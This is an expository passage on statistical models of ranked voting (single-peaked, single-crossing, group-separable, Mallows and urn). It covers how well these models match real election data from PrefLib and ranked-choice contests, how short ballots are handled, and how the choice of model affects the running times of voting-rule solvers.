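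Such values are rare in practice. Lackner and Lackner cite estimates of φ between 0.7 and almost 1 for several real datasets. They also infer from the impartial culture figures that if even a small set of real ballots is single-peaked, chance is a very unlikely explanation. That inference holds only when the alternative explanation is uniformly random ballots. If the voters nearly agree, as in the last rows of the table, a common axis is little evidence of how they think.

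### Closing the axis and adding noise

Votes that are single-peaked on a circle suit orders that have no ends. Szufa and colleagues give the example of choosing a time for a video conference between people in different time zones. On the ring A, B, C, D, the ballot B > A > D > C qualifies because A and D are neighbours, but it is not single-peaked on the line A, B, C, D.

On a ring, Conitzer's procedure gives every allowed ballot the same probability. It chooses among m favourites and then makes m − 2 coin tosses before the last candidate takes the last place, so each of the m × 2^(m−2) ballots is equally likely. On a line, the probabilities are uneven only because the ballot can reach an end, which forces the remaining choices.

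Closing the axis into a ring also removes the guarantee of a Condorcet winner. With three candidates, all six rankings are single-peaked on the ring, so the model is the same as impartial culture, and majority cycles occur in 8.77% of very large elections.

One stray ballot can stop an election from being exactly single-peaked. Boehmer and colleagues therefore apply Mallows noise to the ballots from both samplers and call the results φ-Walsh and φ-Conitzer, where φ is the normalised dispersion.

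For example, with three candidates on the axis A, B, C, a ballot is single-peaked unless it ranks B last. At a norm-φ of 0.6 (φ = 0.5 for three candidates), 21% of noisy Walsh ballots and 24% of noisy Conitzer ballots rank B last, compared with 33% of random ballots. Conitzer's sampler produces more violations because it starts more often from ballots with B second, one swap away from last. Since noise can put B last, majority cycles can occur again.

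### Where real voters' favourites lie

The samplers differ most in where they place the voters' favourites, which can be checked against real data. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2023) turned sports results, music charts and other rankings into 6,000 elections with 15 candidates and 30 voters each. Only 79 (1.3%) were single-peaked. In 78 of these, all voters had the same favourite, and in the other the voters had two different favourites between them.

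Boehmer and Schaar suggest that Walsh's sampler may be more realistic than Conitzer's, since it concentrates the favourites on a few candidates. Walsh's sampler is closer to the real elections, but both samplers produce too many different favourites. With 30 voters and 15 candidates, Conitzer's produces about 13 on average and Walsh's about 8, while the real elections had one. Of the 79 real elections, 77 came from weekly rankings of professional fighters in the same weight class, which change little from one week to the next. These elections are probably single-peaked because their ballots are nearly identical.

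Boehmer and Schaar also looked at the favourites' positions on the axis. At first, all of them lay towards one side, which fits neither sampler. The cause was the algorithm that reconstructs the axis. It places the candidates whom voters rank last at the ends, and it always broke ties in favour of the same side. With random tie-breaking, the favourites moved to the middle.

That result is weak evidence for Walsh's sampler. When all ballots are identical, 2^(m−1) different axes fit them, or 16,384 for 15 candidates. An algorithm that starts with the last-ranked candidate and places each one at a random end of the axis puts the shared favourite in the middle by the same coin tosses as Walsh's sampler, so the favourites would gather there whatever the voters' preferences.

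A better test uses elections that are close to single-peaked. Boehmer and Schaar deleted as few candidates or voters as possible to make each election single-peaked, and recorded where the voters' favourites stood on the axis. When they deleted three candidates, the positions formed a bell-shaped curve that peaked at seventh place. The more candidates they had to delete, the closer the curve's peak was to the centre. These elections fit fewer axes, so the pattern is less likely to come from how the axis was reconstructed.

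However, the curve pools many elections, and those that needed three deletions had only about 1.5 different favourites each. Most of the spread therefore comes from differences between elections, whereas Walsh's sampler should produce a spread among the voters within each election. Deleting voters instead gave a similar curve until 23 of the 30 voters had been deleted. Beyond that, many of the remaining voters had the last candidate on the axis as their favourite, which suggests that the few ballots left were identical.

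The data are stronger evidence against Conitzer's even spread of favourites than for Walsh's particular curve. Among the noisy versions, φ-Walsh also comes closer to real elections than φ-Conitzer in nearly every case. But the elections that Boehmer and Schaar collected include no political contests, where a left–right axis is most plausible and voters may well have favourites at both ends. Conitzer's sampler remains a reasonable choice for such an electorate.

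## Single-crossing and group-separable votes

Single-peaked elections are based on a left-to-right order of the candidates, single-crossing elections on an order of the voters, and group-separable elections on a division of the candidates into groups within groups. All three structures rule out majority cycles when the number of voters is odd.

### Voters in a line

An election is single-crossing if its voters can be ordered so that, going from the first voter to the last, the relative ranking of each pair of candidates changes at most once. The idea comes from work on taxation by James Mirrlees and Kevin Roberts in the 1970s. For example, if voters are ordered by income and one of them prefers the lower of two tax rates, everyone richer should prefer it too.

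Szufa and colleagues give an example with seven voters and four candidates:

| Voter | Ballot | Pair that has just changed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C > D | – |
| 2 | B > A > C > D | A and B |
| 3 | B > C > A > D | A and C |
| 4 | B > C > D > A | A and D |
| 5 | C > B > D > A | B and C |
| 6 | C > D > B > A | B and D |
| 7 | D > C > B > A | C and D |

These are also the seven rankings that voters on an interval can cast for one placement of four candidates. Every interval election is single-crossing, because each pair of candidates changes order only at the midpoint between them.

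As in interval elections, the middle voter's ballot is the majority ranking when the number of voters is odd, because for any pair of candidates, everyone on at least one side of the middle voter agrees with that voter.

Some single-crossing elections are not single-peaked, and vice versa. The ballots D > A > B > C and D > C > B > A are single-crossing, as any two ballots are, but they are not single-peaked on any axis. The ballots A > B > C > D, A > B > D > C, B > A > D > C and B > A > C > D are all single-peaked on the axis C, A, B, D. They contain all four combinations of the orders of A and B with the orders of C and D. If ballots are arranged in a line so that each pair changes order at most once, at most three of these combinations can occur, so the four ballots are not single-crossing.

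### Walking from a ranking to its reverse

With m candidates, a single-crossing election contains at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings, which is 46 for ten candidates and 4,951 for a hundred. A full set of this size forms a walk from one ranking to its reverse, and each step swaps two neighbours. Szufa and colleagues generate elections from such walks:

1. Start with the ranking 1 > 2 > … > m and record it.
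2. Pick a candidate at random. If the candidate directly above has a smaller number, swap the two and record the new ranking. Otherwise, pick again.
3. Stop when the ranking is fully reversed, then shuffle the candidates' names.
4. Draw each vote from the recorded rankings with equal probability.

They call this approach "quite ad hoc" and use it because they know of no efficient way to sample single-crossing elections uniformly. The walks are not equally likely. With four candidates, the procedure gives eight of the 16 walks a probability of 1/12 and the other eight, including the one in the table, a probability of 1/24. A walk is less likely if it passes through rankings with many possible swaps, because there are more alternatives at those steps.

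A program could make all walks equally likely by weighting each swap by the number of ways to finish the walk afterwards, but a table of those numbers has an entry for each of the m! rankings. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026) gives an exact sampler that needs preparation time proportional to m × m!. Combinatorialists call these walks sorting networks and can draw them uniformly in polynomial time.

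Even choosing the walk uniformly would not make the elections uniform, because elections that fit more walks come up more often. With two voters and three candidates, every election is single-crossing, so a uniform sampler would produce two identical ballots with probability 1/6. Drawing both votes from a walk of four rankings produces identical ballots with probability 1/4.

The shortcut's effect on the walks is only partly known. A comparison with the exact sampler covered three to nine candidates, with up to 1,000 sets of rankings per method and size. The two methods gave nearly identical distributions of outer diversity, which reflects how close an arbitrary ranking is to the nearest one in the set. This is reassuring, but it covers only one property at small sizes, and the maps of elections use walks with 100 candidates.

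The last step of the procedure affects the elections more than the choice of walk does. Two rankings k steps apart on a walk differ on exactly k pairs of candidates, so two random voters disagree on about a third of all pairs, whichever walk the program took. The average voter disagrees with the middle ranking on a quarter of the pairs, as in a Mallows election with a norm-φ of 0.5. In interval elections, two voters disagree on 41.7% of pairs, because the midpoints cluster in the centre and many voters stand to one side of most of them. This helps explain why Szufa and colleagues found their single-crossing elections fairly close to Mallows and urn elections and quite far from interval elections, even though interval elections are also single-crossing.

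### Trees with reversible branches

The economist Ken-ichi Inada introduced group-separable elections in 1964. As Szufa recalls his definition, an election is group-separable if any set of two or more candidates can be split into two parts so that each voter ranks one part entirely above the other. Alexander Karpov restated this in 2019 with a tree whose leaves are the candidates. A ballot fits the tree if you can produce it by reversing the order of the branches at some of the branching points and reading the leaves from left to right.

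Faliszewski and colleagues interpret the branches as features of the candidates. Suppose A and B are beach resorts, and C and D are cities. A balanced tree first separates the beaches from the cities, then A from B and C from D. A voter who prefers cities reverses the top branching, which gives C > D > A > B. If this voter also prefers D to C, the ballot becomes D > C > A > B.

A caterpillar tree splits off one candidate at a time. With four candidates, for example, it can separate A from the rest, then B from C and D, and finally C from D. Starting from A > B > C > D, reversing the first branching moves A to the bottom and reversing the last puts D above C, so the ballot is B > D > C > A. This tree cannot produce D > C > A > B, because A must come first or last.

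To sample a vote, a program tosses a fair coin at each branching point of the tree to decide whether to reverse the order of the branches. A binary tree over m candidates has m − 1 branching points, so it allows 2^(m−1) ballots, all equally likely. For ten candidates that is 512, the same as the number of ballots that are single-peaked on a given axis.

Group-separable votes cannot produce majority cycles when the number of voters is odd. For any three candidates, the tree separates one from the other two, and every voter ranks that one either above both or below both. It therefore wins both of its contests or loses both. In each vote, a single coin toss decides the order of any two candidates, so in a large electorate each contest is close to a tie. Impartial culture also produces near-ties, but it can also produce cycles. An experimenter who gets odd results from a voting rule under impartial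 culture can use group-separable votes to check whether close contests alone are enough to explain them.

### Why a balanced tree looks like uniformity

In a balanced tree with eight candidates, three coin tosses determine each candidate's position on the ballot. The first puts the candidate in the top or bottom half, the second in the upper or lower part of that half, and the third in one of the two remaining places. All eight places are equally likely, so the expected frequency matrix is the uniformity matrix. Boehmer and colleagues prove this whenever the number of candidates is a power of two. The elections on the map of Szufa and colleagues have 100 candidates. Because 100 is not a power of two, the tree is not perfectly symmetric, and these elections lie a short distance from uniformity.

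The voters are sharply divided, which the matrix does not show. The top branching decides 16 of the 28 pairs, so two voters who agree on it differ on 6 pairs on average, while two who disagree on it differ on 22. Faliszewski and colleagues accordingly find some polarisation in group-separable elections, especially balanced ones.

In a caterpillar tree with eight candidates, the first branching decides only 7 of the 28 pairs, so the voters do not fall into two clear camps. Here the frequency matrix instead makes the votes look more polarised than they are. With 100 candidates, it is within about 0.08 of the antagonism matrix by normalised positionwise distance, but two caterpillar voters typically disagree on 44% to 56% of the pairs, not on all or none of them as they would under antagonism.

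### From caterpillars to single-peaked ballots

If the candidates are numbered in the order in which the caterpillar splits them off, each ballot that fits it ranks some of the candidates first, in increasing order, and then the rest in decreasing order (Kraiczy and Elkind, 2022, *Explaining Preferences by Multiple Patterns in Voters' Behavior*). An example is 2 > 4 > 3 > 1, which is the ballot B > D > C > A.

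Boehmer and colleagues show that these ballots correspond one to one with single-peaked ballots. If candidate j is in place i on the caterpillar ballot, candidate i goes in place m − j + 1 on the single-peaked ballot. In the example, candidate 2 is first, so candidate 1 goes in place 3. Candidate 4 is second, so candidate 2 goes in place 1. Placing candidates 3 and 4 the same way gives 2 > 3 > 1 > 4, which is single-peaked on the axis 1, 2, 3, 4.

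The link works because both samplers run the same procedure with candidates and places swapped. Walsh's sampler fills the places from last to first, each with a candidate from either end of the remaining axis. The caterpillar sampler takes the candidates in order and puts each in the top or bottom remaining place.

The caterpillar's frequency matrix is therefore Walsh's with rows and columns exchanged. In a caterpillar election, half the voters put the first candidate at the top and half at the bottom, while the last candidate is usually near the middle.

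The correspondence preserves position counts but not the distances between ballots. With ten candidates, two Walsh voters disagree on 23% of candidate pairs on average, while two caterpillar voters disagree on 50%.

### Repairing other elections

In September 2026, *Nearly Group-Separable Elections*, by Piotr Faliszewski, Jan Jabrocki and others, measured how close elections from other models come to these structures. It counts the swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to make all ballots fit one tree, using the tree that needs the fewest. Finding that minimum is NP-complete for caterpillar trees even with four voters. The experiments used 1,000 elections per model, each with 8 candidates and 96 voters. The table shows the average number of swaps per voter. Reversing a whole ballot takes 28 swaps.

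| Model | Nearest caterpillar | Nearest balanced tree | Nearest tree of any shape | Nearest single-peaked axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows, norm-φ = 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Mallows, norm-φ = 0.5 | 3.99 | 4.62 | 3.98 | 3.67 |
| Impartial culture | 4.82 | 6.57 | 4.82 | 7.00 |
| Urn, α = 0.5 | 1.96 | 3.34 | 1.80 | 2.62 |
| Interval | 1.36 | 1.69 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Square | 2.88 | 3.69 | 2.59 | 2.81 |
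| Five-dimensional cube | 3.88 | 5.09 | 3.82 | 4.29 |
| Single-crossing | 2.76 | 3.39 | 2.48 | 1.63 |
| Single-peaked (Walsh) | 2.46 | 2.79 | 2.27 | 0 |
| Single-peaked (Conitzer) | 1.92 | 1.86 | 1.67 | 0 |

Mallows elections with little noise come closest to fitting a tree, but mostly because their voters agree. Identical ballots fit every tree, and at a norm-φ of 0.1, making all ballots equal to the central ranking would take only 1.4 swaps per voter. Interval elections are more informative because their voters disagree a great deal, yet fitting a tree takes less than one swap per voter.

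Impartial culture elections are the furthest from any tree, and all 1,000 of them were closer to a caterpillar than to a balanced tree or an axis. With eight candidates, each of these three structures allows 128 of the 40,320 rankings, but the caterpillar's are more spread out, so a random ballot is nearer to one of them.

The team then tested repairs on 200 elections from each of several models, counting a repair as successful if the original and repaired elections shared at least one winner. The success rate was at least 50% overall and was higher when the original election had more structure.

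The caterpillar repairs often needed the fewest swaps but were the least likely to keep the winner under plurality and Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by their head-to-head victories. This is probably because a caterpillar forces one candidate to the top or bottom of every ballot, which can redistribute first places with few swaps. Under Borda, the caterpillar repairs kept the winner about as often as the others. Balanced trees kept the winner most often under Copeland's rule, and single-peaked axes did so under plurality. A small swap distance therefore does not guarantee that results for the structured election also hold for the original.

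### Testing algorithms at the edges

Neither structure is likely to fit a large real electorate exactly, so the two families are more useful for testing algorithms than for modelling real voters. Many election problems that are NP-hard in general have fast algorithms for single-peaked, single-crossing or balanced group-separable ballots, and researchers need such ballots to time those algorithms. However, many of the problems that become easy for balanced group-separable ballots stay hard for caterpillar ones.

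The difference also shows up in running times. Dodgson's rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps to become a Condorcet winner, and finding that candidate is NP-hard. When Szufa and colleagues ran a standard solver on their 480 elections, it took a similar time on almost every model but notably longer on caterpillar elections. Without those elections, the solver's running time would have looked much more predictable than it is.

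## How the models compare with real ranked ballots

Every model so far produces complete rankings, but real voters often rank only a few candidates. PrefLib has ballots from several constituencies in Ireland's 2002 general election, each with 9 to 14 candidates and about 30,000 to 64,000 voters. Most of these voters ranked only their top candidates. Sports results can also be incomplete, because a driver who retires from a Formula 1 race has no finishing position.

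Many real elections also have too few candidates for researchers to tell the models apart. Of the 701 elections Boehmer and Schaar counted in PrefLib, fewer than a quarter had at least ten candidates and not too many ties. With four candidates there are only 24 possible rankings, so elections from different models look alike. Szufa and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers generated pairs of elections with 50 voters each and deleted voters until the two matched exactly. With four candidates, deleting 20% to 50% of the voters was often enough, even when the two elections came from different models. With ten candidates, it typically took 85% to 97%.

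### Turning real ballots into complete ones

Early comparisons converted real data into elections of a standard size, usually 10 candidates and 100 complete ballots. According to *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes*, researchers removed candidates, for example those who did worst, filled in incomplete ballots, and drew a fixed number of votes.

Each step can distort the result. Deleting the worst candidates can make the electorate look more divided, because most voters may agree on ranking them last. Some researchers added the missing candidates in random order, which moves the election towards uniformity. If a voter ranks three of ten candidates and a program shuffles the other seven, 21 of the 45 pairs on that ballot are ordered at random. Other researchers filled the gaps using other voters' preferences, which can create agreement that does not exist.

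Boehmer and Schaar deleted voters and candidates until every remaining voter ranked every remaining candidate, so they did not have to fill gaps with comparisons that no voter made. Finding the largest complete election this way is NP-hard, so they used a heuristic. The deletions bias the choice of candidates. In their daily Spotify charts, where each country is a voter, the average number of songs per election fell from 248 to 21. The remaining songs charted in almost every country, so the songs on which countries' tastes differ most were removed.

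To reach 30 votes per election, they drew votes at random with replacement. Their city rankings contain only 12 ballots, so 30 draws produce about 11 different rankings. The repeated ballots look like the blocs in an urn election, but they come from the resampling, not from voters copying each other.

### Fitting three models to 165 elections

In their 2022 work on expected frequency matrices, Boehmer and colleagues tested how well three models describe converted elections. They used 15 elections from each of eleven sources, with 10 candidates and 100 voters in each election. Four sources were political (North Dublin, the city councils of Glasgow and Aspen, and non-profit and professional organisations), four were sports (the Tour de France, the Giro d'Italia, speed skating and figure skating), and three were surveys about T-shirt designs, sushi and cities.

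The three models were the Mallows model and noisy versions of the two single-peaked samplers, φ-Walsh and φ-Conitzer. Each was fitted using its expected frequency matrix, as described earlier for the Mallows model. The best of the three was at an average normalised positionwise distance of 0.14 from the real elections. Sampling noise alone accounts for about 0.09 in impartial culture elections of this size. The difference of 0.05 probably understates the misfit, because samples from less noisy Mallows models lie closer to their matrices than impartial culture samples do.

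The Mallows model fitted best in all but 20 elections. On average, the nearest Mallows matrix was 0.0007 further from the election than the nearest matrix of any model, while the nearest φ-Walsh matrix was 0.03 further. φ-Conitzer fitted better than φ-Walsh in only three elections. Boehmer and colleagues caution that φ-Walsh may do well partly because most of the real elections fall in the one area of the map that it covers.

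Frequency matrices and maximum likelihood give very similar estimates of dispersion, with a correlation of 0.98 and a difference of at most 0.20. They also give similar central rankings, on average 2.8 swaps apart out of a possible 45. Both methods used the same converted ballots, so their agreement does not show that the estimates describe the original voters.

The table shows seven elections that Boehmer and colleagues picked out. The last three columns give the distance to the best-fitting version of each model.

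| Election | Source | norm-φ of the best Mallows fit | Mallows | φ-Walsh | φ-Conitzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Figure skating | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 2 | Figure skating | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Aspen city council | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 4 | Figure skating | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 5 | Speed skating | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 6 | North Dublin | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
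| 7 | Survey about cities | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

No model fits elections 1 and 2. Their distances of 0.32 and 0.24 are far larger than sampling noise could explain, and Boehmer and colleagues leave finding a suitable model as an open challenge. Election 4 comes from the same figure skating data, yet the Mallows model describes it well. Two speed skating elections also differ widely, with the Mallows model fitting one best at a norm-φ of 0.32 and the other at 0.76. Knowing where an election comes from is therefore not always enough to choose a model or a parameter.

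By contrast, all three models fit Election 7 equally well. The Mallows fit describes voters who rank almost at random, while the other two describe voters who share a left-to-right axis but depart from it fairly often. When ballots are close to uniformly random, a short distance is therefore weak evidence of how the voters think.

Boehmer and colleagues also tried a mixture in which some voters' rankings scatter around the reverse of the central ranking. This reduced the average distance by only about 0.02, and for most elections the best share of reversed voters was zero or close to it. The method can usually detect such a group, and its estimate of the reversed share was off by 0.07 on average across 95 simulated mixtures.

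Mallows mixtures with several groups are harder to estimate, especially from short rankings. In *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) asked 1,152 people to compare four or five countries, films or paintings, and fitted Mallows models with separate groups for experts and non-experts. They then simulated votes from the fitted model and fitted the model again to those votes. With two groups, the second estimate of dispersion differed from the first by 3% for experts and 37% for non-experts. With three groups, the difference for experts rose to 80%. Estimates that change this much are a poor guide to real voters.

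### Measuring incomplete ballots directly

*Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* aims to compare real elections without converting them. An ideal distance would equal the isomorphic swap distance, or the positionwise distance, whenever two elections have the same size. It would also treat all identity elections as the same, however many candidates they have, and do the same for uniformity elections and for antagonism elections.

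They proved that no such distance exists. For the swap version, the proof uses the normalised swap distance between antagonism and uniformity, which is 4/9 with three candidates and 11/18 with four. If the two antagonism elections were at distance zero from each other, and the two uniformity elections were too, these distances would have to be equal.

They settled for two distances that each meet some of the requirements. The first extends the positionwise distance. If a voter ranks three of ten candidates, each of the other seven gets an equal share of places 4 to 10 in the frequency matrix. To compare elections with different numbers of candidates, the method measures positions on a scale from 0 (top) to 1 (bottom) and copies the columns. If one election has four candidates and the other has six, it uses three copies of each column from the first and two from the second, so that both have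 twelve columns.

The second distance, DAP, describes each election by its diversity, agreement and polarisation and takes the straight-line distance between the two sets of numbers. The indices are close to those described earlier, with a few changes:

- Two voters who both leave a pair of candidates unranked agree on that pair. If only one of them ranks the pair, it adds half a swap to their distance.
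- A pair's agreement is either the majority's margin or the share of voters who leave both candidates unranked, whichever is larger.
- Diversity is the average of κ₁ to κ₅ alone, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The scores for diversity, agreement and polarisation, in that order, are (0, 1, 0) for identity and (0.2, 0, 1) for antagonism. For uniformity, they approach (1, 0, 0) as the number of candidates grows.

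The two distances treat unranked candidates differently. Suppose there are ten candidates and every voter ranks only A. DAP treats the other nine as equally bad in every voter's view, so the voters all agree and the election is the same as identity. The positionwise method treats each vote as part of a full ranking that the voter did not report, with every way of completing it equally likely. By the original positionwise formula, this election is 0.81 from identity and 0.27 from uniformity.

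To test the distances, the researchers generated complete elections with 16 candidates and cut off the bottom of every ballot. When voters still ranked at least half of the candidates, truncation moved most elections by less than 5% of the largest distance in the data under DAP, although it moved impartial culture by up to 15% and antagonism by up to 30%. Under the positionwise distance, it moved all of them by less than 20%. DAP also made it easier to recognise elections from the same model when they had different numbers of candidates.

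Both distances worked poorly when ballots had gaps in the middle, such as those left by drivers who retire from a race. Removing half of the candidates from each ballot at random moved Mallows elections with a norm-φ of 0.25 by about half of the largest distance under either measure. Random removals also change the top of the ballot, since lower-ranked candidates move up.

### Where the PrefLib elections fall

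The researchers then used DAP to map PrefLib elections from their unprocessed ballots. These elections had 3 to about 2,600 candidates and 4 to about 64,000 voters. The researchers included at most ten elections per dataset, so that large datasets would not dominate, and left out several datasets in which one ranking changes slowly over time. For comparison, they added generated elections with 20 candidates and 1,000 voters.

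Most of the real elections lie between three groups of generated ones:

| Model | Range that matches most PrefLib elections |
|---|---|
| Points in a cube | 2 to 10 dimensions |
| Mallows | norm-φ from 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Urn | α from 0.2 to 0.5, or up to 2 to include large blocs of identical votes |

The ranges for the Mallows and urn models are rough. The researchers marked the part of the map that contains most PrefLib elections, excluding those very close to identity, and noted which parameter values produce elections there. As a check, they found the closest generated election for each real one. Most of these were Mallows or urn elections with a parameter in the recommended range, and cube elections with 5 or 10 dimensions were also common. One exception was a Minneapolis election, whose closest match was an urn election with α = 3.62. The Minneapolis election allowed write-in votes and had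 nearly 500 candidates, most of whom hardly anyone ranked.

The ranges are useful mainly because they exclude impartial culture, which has a norm-φ of 1, and the intervals that many experiments use. They also exclude much of what the usual random draws produce. If norm-φ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, half of the Mallows elections fall outside the range. Under the Gamma distribution that map makers use for the urn model, half of the draws exceed 0.5.

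Some earlier map studies called the urn model unrealistic, but the researchers say their results counter this. The treatment of short ballots may explain part of the difference. Voters who rank only one of ten candidates can cast only ten different ballots, so large blocs of identical votes are inevitable. Urn elections with complete ballots also have such blocs, because the model copies votes, and DAP places the two kinds of election close together. The match is therefore better evidence that the urn model reproduces the diversity and agreement of short ballots than that real voters have identical complete rankings.

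The map also has an area with many PrefLib elections and no generated ones, even though the comparison included every family described in the earlier sections except single-crossing votes. The researchers suggest looking for new models to cover this area.

Political elections and surveys fall in roughly the same part of the map, so the researchers suggest that experiments might treat them alike. Nearly all of the sports elections, by contrast, are closer to identity than to uniformity. Figure skating elections are the closest to identity, since the judges mark the same performances on the same day. Formula 1 seasons vary more because the races take place over a whole year.

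How close real elections appear to uniformity depends on the distance used to draw the map. When the researchers drew a second map with the positionwise distance, leaving out elections with more than 200 candidates, many elections moved much closer to uniformity. These included political elections from New South Wales and Glasgow, where voters often rank only a few candidates. A norm-φ read off one map may therefore not hold on the other. Election 6 in the earlier table, from North Dublin, has a fitted norm-φ of 0.75, just above the range from the DAP map.

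### Why few elections look polarised

The area around antagonism is nearly empty on every map of real elections. Szufa and colleagues found this on their map of converted elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters, and they report that some models easily generate elections there. On the DAP map, only a few kinds of election lean weakly toward antagonism: web search rankings with four votes each, Netflix rankings of three or four films, and votes for the president of the American Psychological Association, where academics and clinicians disagree.

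Some of this apparent polarisation may result from having few candidates. In an election with three candidates in which all six rankings are equally common, DAP gives a diversity of 0.42, an agreement of 0 and a polarisation of 0.56. This election is at a distance of 0.50 from antagonism and 0.80 from uniformity with many candidates. The Netflix elections are about this small, so their position may be of little use for learning about the viewers.

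Short ballots can also hide real polarisation. Suppose ten candidates stand and voters form two hostile blocs of equal size, one ranking only A and the other only B. Because both blocs leave the other eight candidates unranked, the agreement index is 0.80 and polarisation is only 0.20. By DAP, the election is 0.29 from identity and 1.14 from antagonism. By the original positionwise formula, it is 0.24 from uniformity. If the two blocs had ranked all ten candidates in opposite orders, both distances would have placed the election exactly at antagonism. Filling in the ballots at random would not reveal the conflict either, because most of each ballot would be in random order.

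The evidence against polarisation is therefore strongest where voters rank every option, as in surveys about sushi, but few people would expect two hostile camps there anyway. The maps cannot establish whether voters are polarised in political elections with short ballots.

### Ranked-choice elections in three countries

McCune and Wilson tested how often instant-runoff voting elects a weak candidate, using both real and simulated ballots. The real ballots came from 325 elections in Australia, 1,128 in Scottish local government and 401 in the United States, including 27 from the American Psychological Association. Earlier researchers had also simulated three-candidate elections with points in a plane. McCune and Wilson cite Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman, who used two-dimensional models to estimate how often voting rules produce paradoxes.

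McCune and Wilson studied elections with three candidates. Most of the real elections had more, so they ran the instant-runoff count on each until three candidates were left. Many voters ranked only one of these three, which McCune and Wilson call a bullet vote. To make the ballots comparable with the models, they completed each candidate's bullet votes in the same proportions as the longer ballots that ranked that candidate first. If 30 voters rank A > B > C and 20 rank A > C > B, then 100 bullet votes for A become 60 ballots ranking A > B > C and 40 ranking A > C > B.

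The table shows how often the instant-runoff winner is the weakest candidate by three measures. The Borda loser has the lowest Borda score. The Bucklin loser has the fewest first places if some candidate has a majority of them, and otherwise the fewest first and second places combined. In the models with camps, each camp has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the unequal camps contain 60% and 40% of the voters.

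| Source of the ballots | Borda loser | Bucklin loser | Most last places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, one normal distribution | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Plane, normal on both axes | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Plane, normal on one axis, two equal camps on the other | 1.3% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Plane, normal on one axis, two unequal camps on the other | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Plane, two equal camps on both axes | 12.1% | 2.2% | 8.5% |
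| Impartial culture | 2.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 1.8% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| Australia | 0.3% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Scotland | 1.5% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| Scotland, one candidate per party | 1.4% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| United States | 0.2% | 2.2% | 2.7% |

The zeros for the line are exact. With three candidates on a line, no voter puts the middle one last, so one of the end candidates has a majority of the last places. That candidate loses both head-to-head contests and cannot win under instant-runoff voting. Some real elections are won by the candidate with the most last places, so a single left–right axis with complete ballots does not describe them all.

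Impartial culture predicts worse results than American elections show on all three measures, by a factor of about 2.6 or more. A plane with camps on one axis fits better. With equal camps, it comes close to the Scottish elections with one candidate per party on the first two measures, while the version with unequal camps is nearer to the American elections. These matches are weak support for any particular model, because the counts are tiny (only one of the 401 American winners was a Borda loser) and, with this many models, one is likely to come close to the data by luck. McCune and Wilson conclude that the real elections do not map precisely onto any of their spatial models.

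The full Scottish data show that the type of election matters. Most of these elections fill three or four seats, so parties run several candidates each. When McCune and Wilson kept only the strongest candidate from each party, the share of winners who also had the most last-place rankings fell from 9.0% to 3.4%.

More than 99% of both the real elections and the simulated spatial ones have a Condorcet winner. By contrast, impartial culture predicts a majority cycle in 8.77% of large elections with three candidates, and impartial anonymous culture predicts one in 6.25%. One of the rare real cycles occurred in a Minneapolis city council election in 2021. Among the final three candidates, Arab beat Gordon, Gordon beat Worlobah, and Worlobah, who won the seat, beat Arab by 4,056 votes to 4,037.

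An urn model with α in the range from the PrefLib map can also produce too many cycles, even if it matches the diversity and agreement of real ballots. With three candidates and a very large electorate, it produces cycles in 5.8% of elections at α = 0.2 and 3.4% at α = 0.5, compared with less than 1% of real ranked-choice elections. Mallows models avoid this problem because their probability of a cycle approaches zero as the electorate grows, at any norm-φ below 1.

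The treatment of bullet votes matters as much as the choice of model. With completed ballots, the Bucklin loser won 62 Scottish, 11 Australian and 9 American elections. With the ballots as cast, it won 26, 0 and 2. In simulations with two equal camps on both axes, the Borda loser wins 12.1% of elections if every ballot is complete. If each voter has a 35% chance of casting a bullet vote, and each unranked candidate is counted as halfway between second and third place, the figure drops to 0.3%.

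The 35% is the median rate of bullet votes in American elections with three candidates, excluding those in which one candidate has more than 70% of the first places. In those races, voters usually cast many more bullet votes, presumably because they know that only their favourite has a chance. The simulated voters shorten their ballots at random, however close the race is.

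## How the choice of model changes experimental results

Instant-runoff voting looked better or worse depending on how McCune and Wilson treated short ballots. Similarly, in experiments with complete ballots, the model that generates the votes can determine how long an algorithm runs, which of two algorithms looks better and how often a voting rule fails.

### Solver times

On Szufa and colleagues' map of 480 elections, the Borda winner's score rises smoothly from the line between uniformity and antagonism towards identity. With 100 candidates and 100 voters, this score lies between 4,950 points, when all candidates tie, and 9,900, when every voter ranks the winner first. The winner of an impartial culture election typically scores about 5,700 points, while the candidate ranked first in a Mallows model's central ranking averages about 8,200 at a norm-φ of 0.5.

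Solver times are less predictable. Harmonic Borda elects a committee. For each voter, it goes through the committee members in the voter's order of preference and counts the candidates ranked above each. It adds the first count, half the second, a third of the third and so on, and the committee with the lowest total over all voters wins. If three voters rank A > B > C > D and one ranks D > C > B > A, the committee of A and B gets 1/2 from each of the first three and 2 + 3/2 from the fourth, or 5 in total. Finding the best committee is NP-hard, so Szufa and colleagues used a general-purpose optimisation solver, as they did for Dodgson's rule.

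| Model | Harmonic Borda, average seconds | Dodgson, average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 156 | 251 |
| Mallows, random norm-φ | 17 | 264 |
| Urn, random α | 11 | 30 |
| Interval | 12 | 213 |
| Five-dimensional cube | 11 | 251 |
| Circle | 23 | 222 |
| Sphere | 127 | 231 |
| Sphere in four dimensions | 1,614 | 232 |
| Single-peaked (Walsh) | 4 | 281 |
| Single-peaked (Conitzer) | 12 | 253 |
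| Caterpillar | 45 | 513 |

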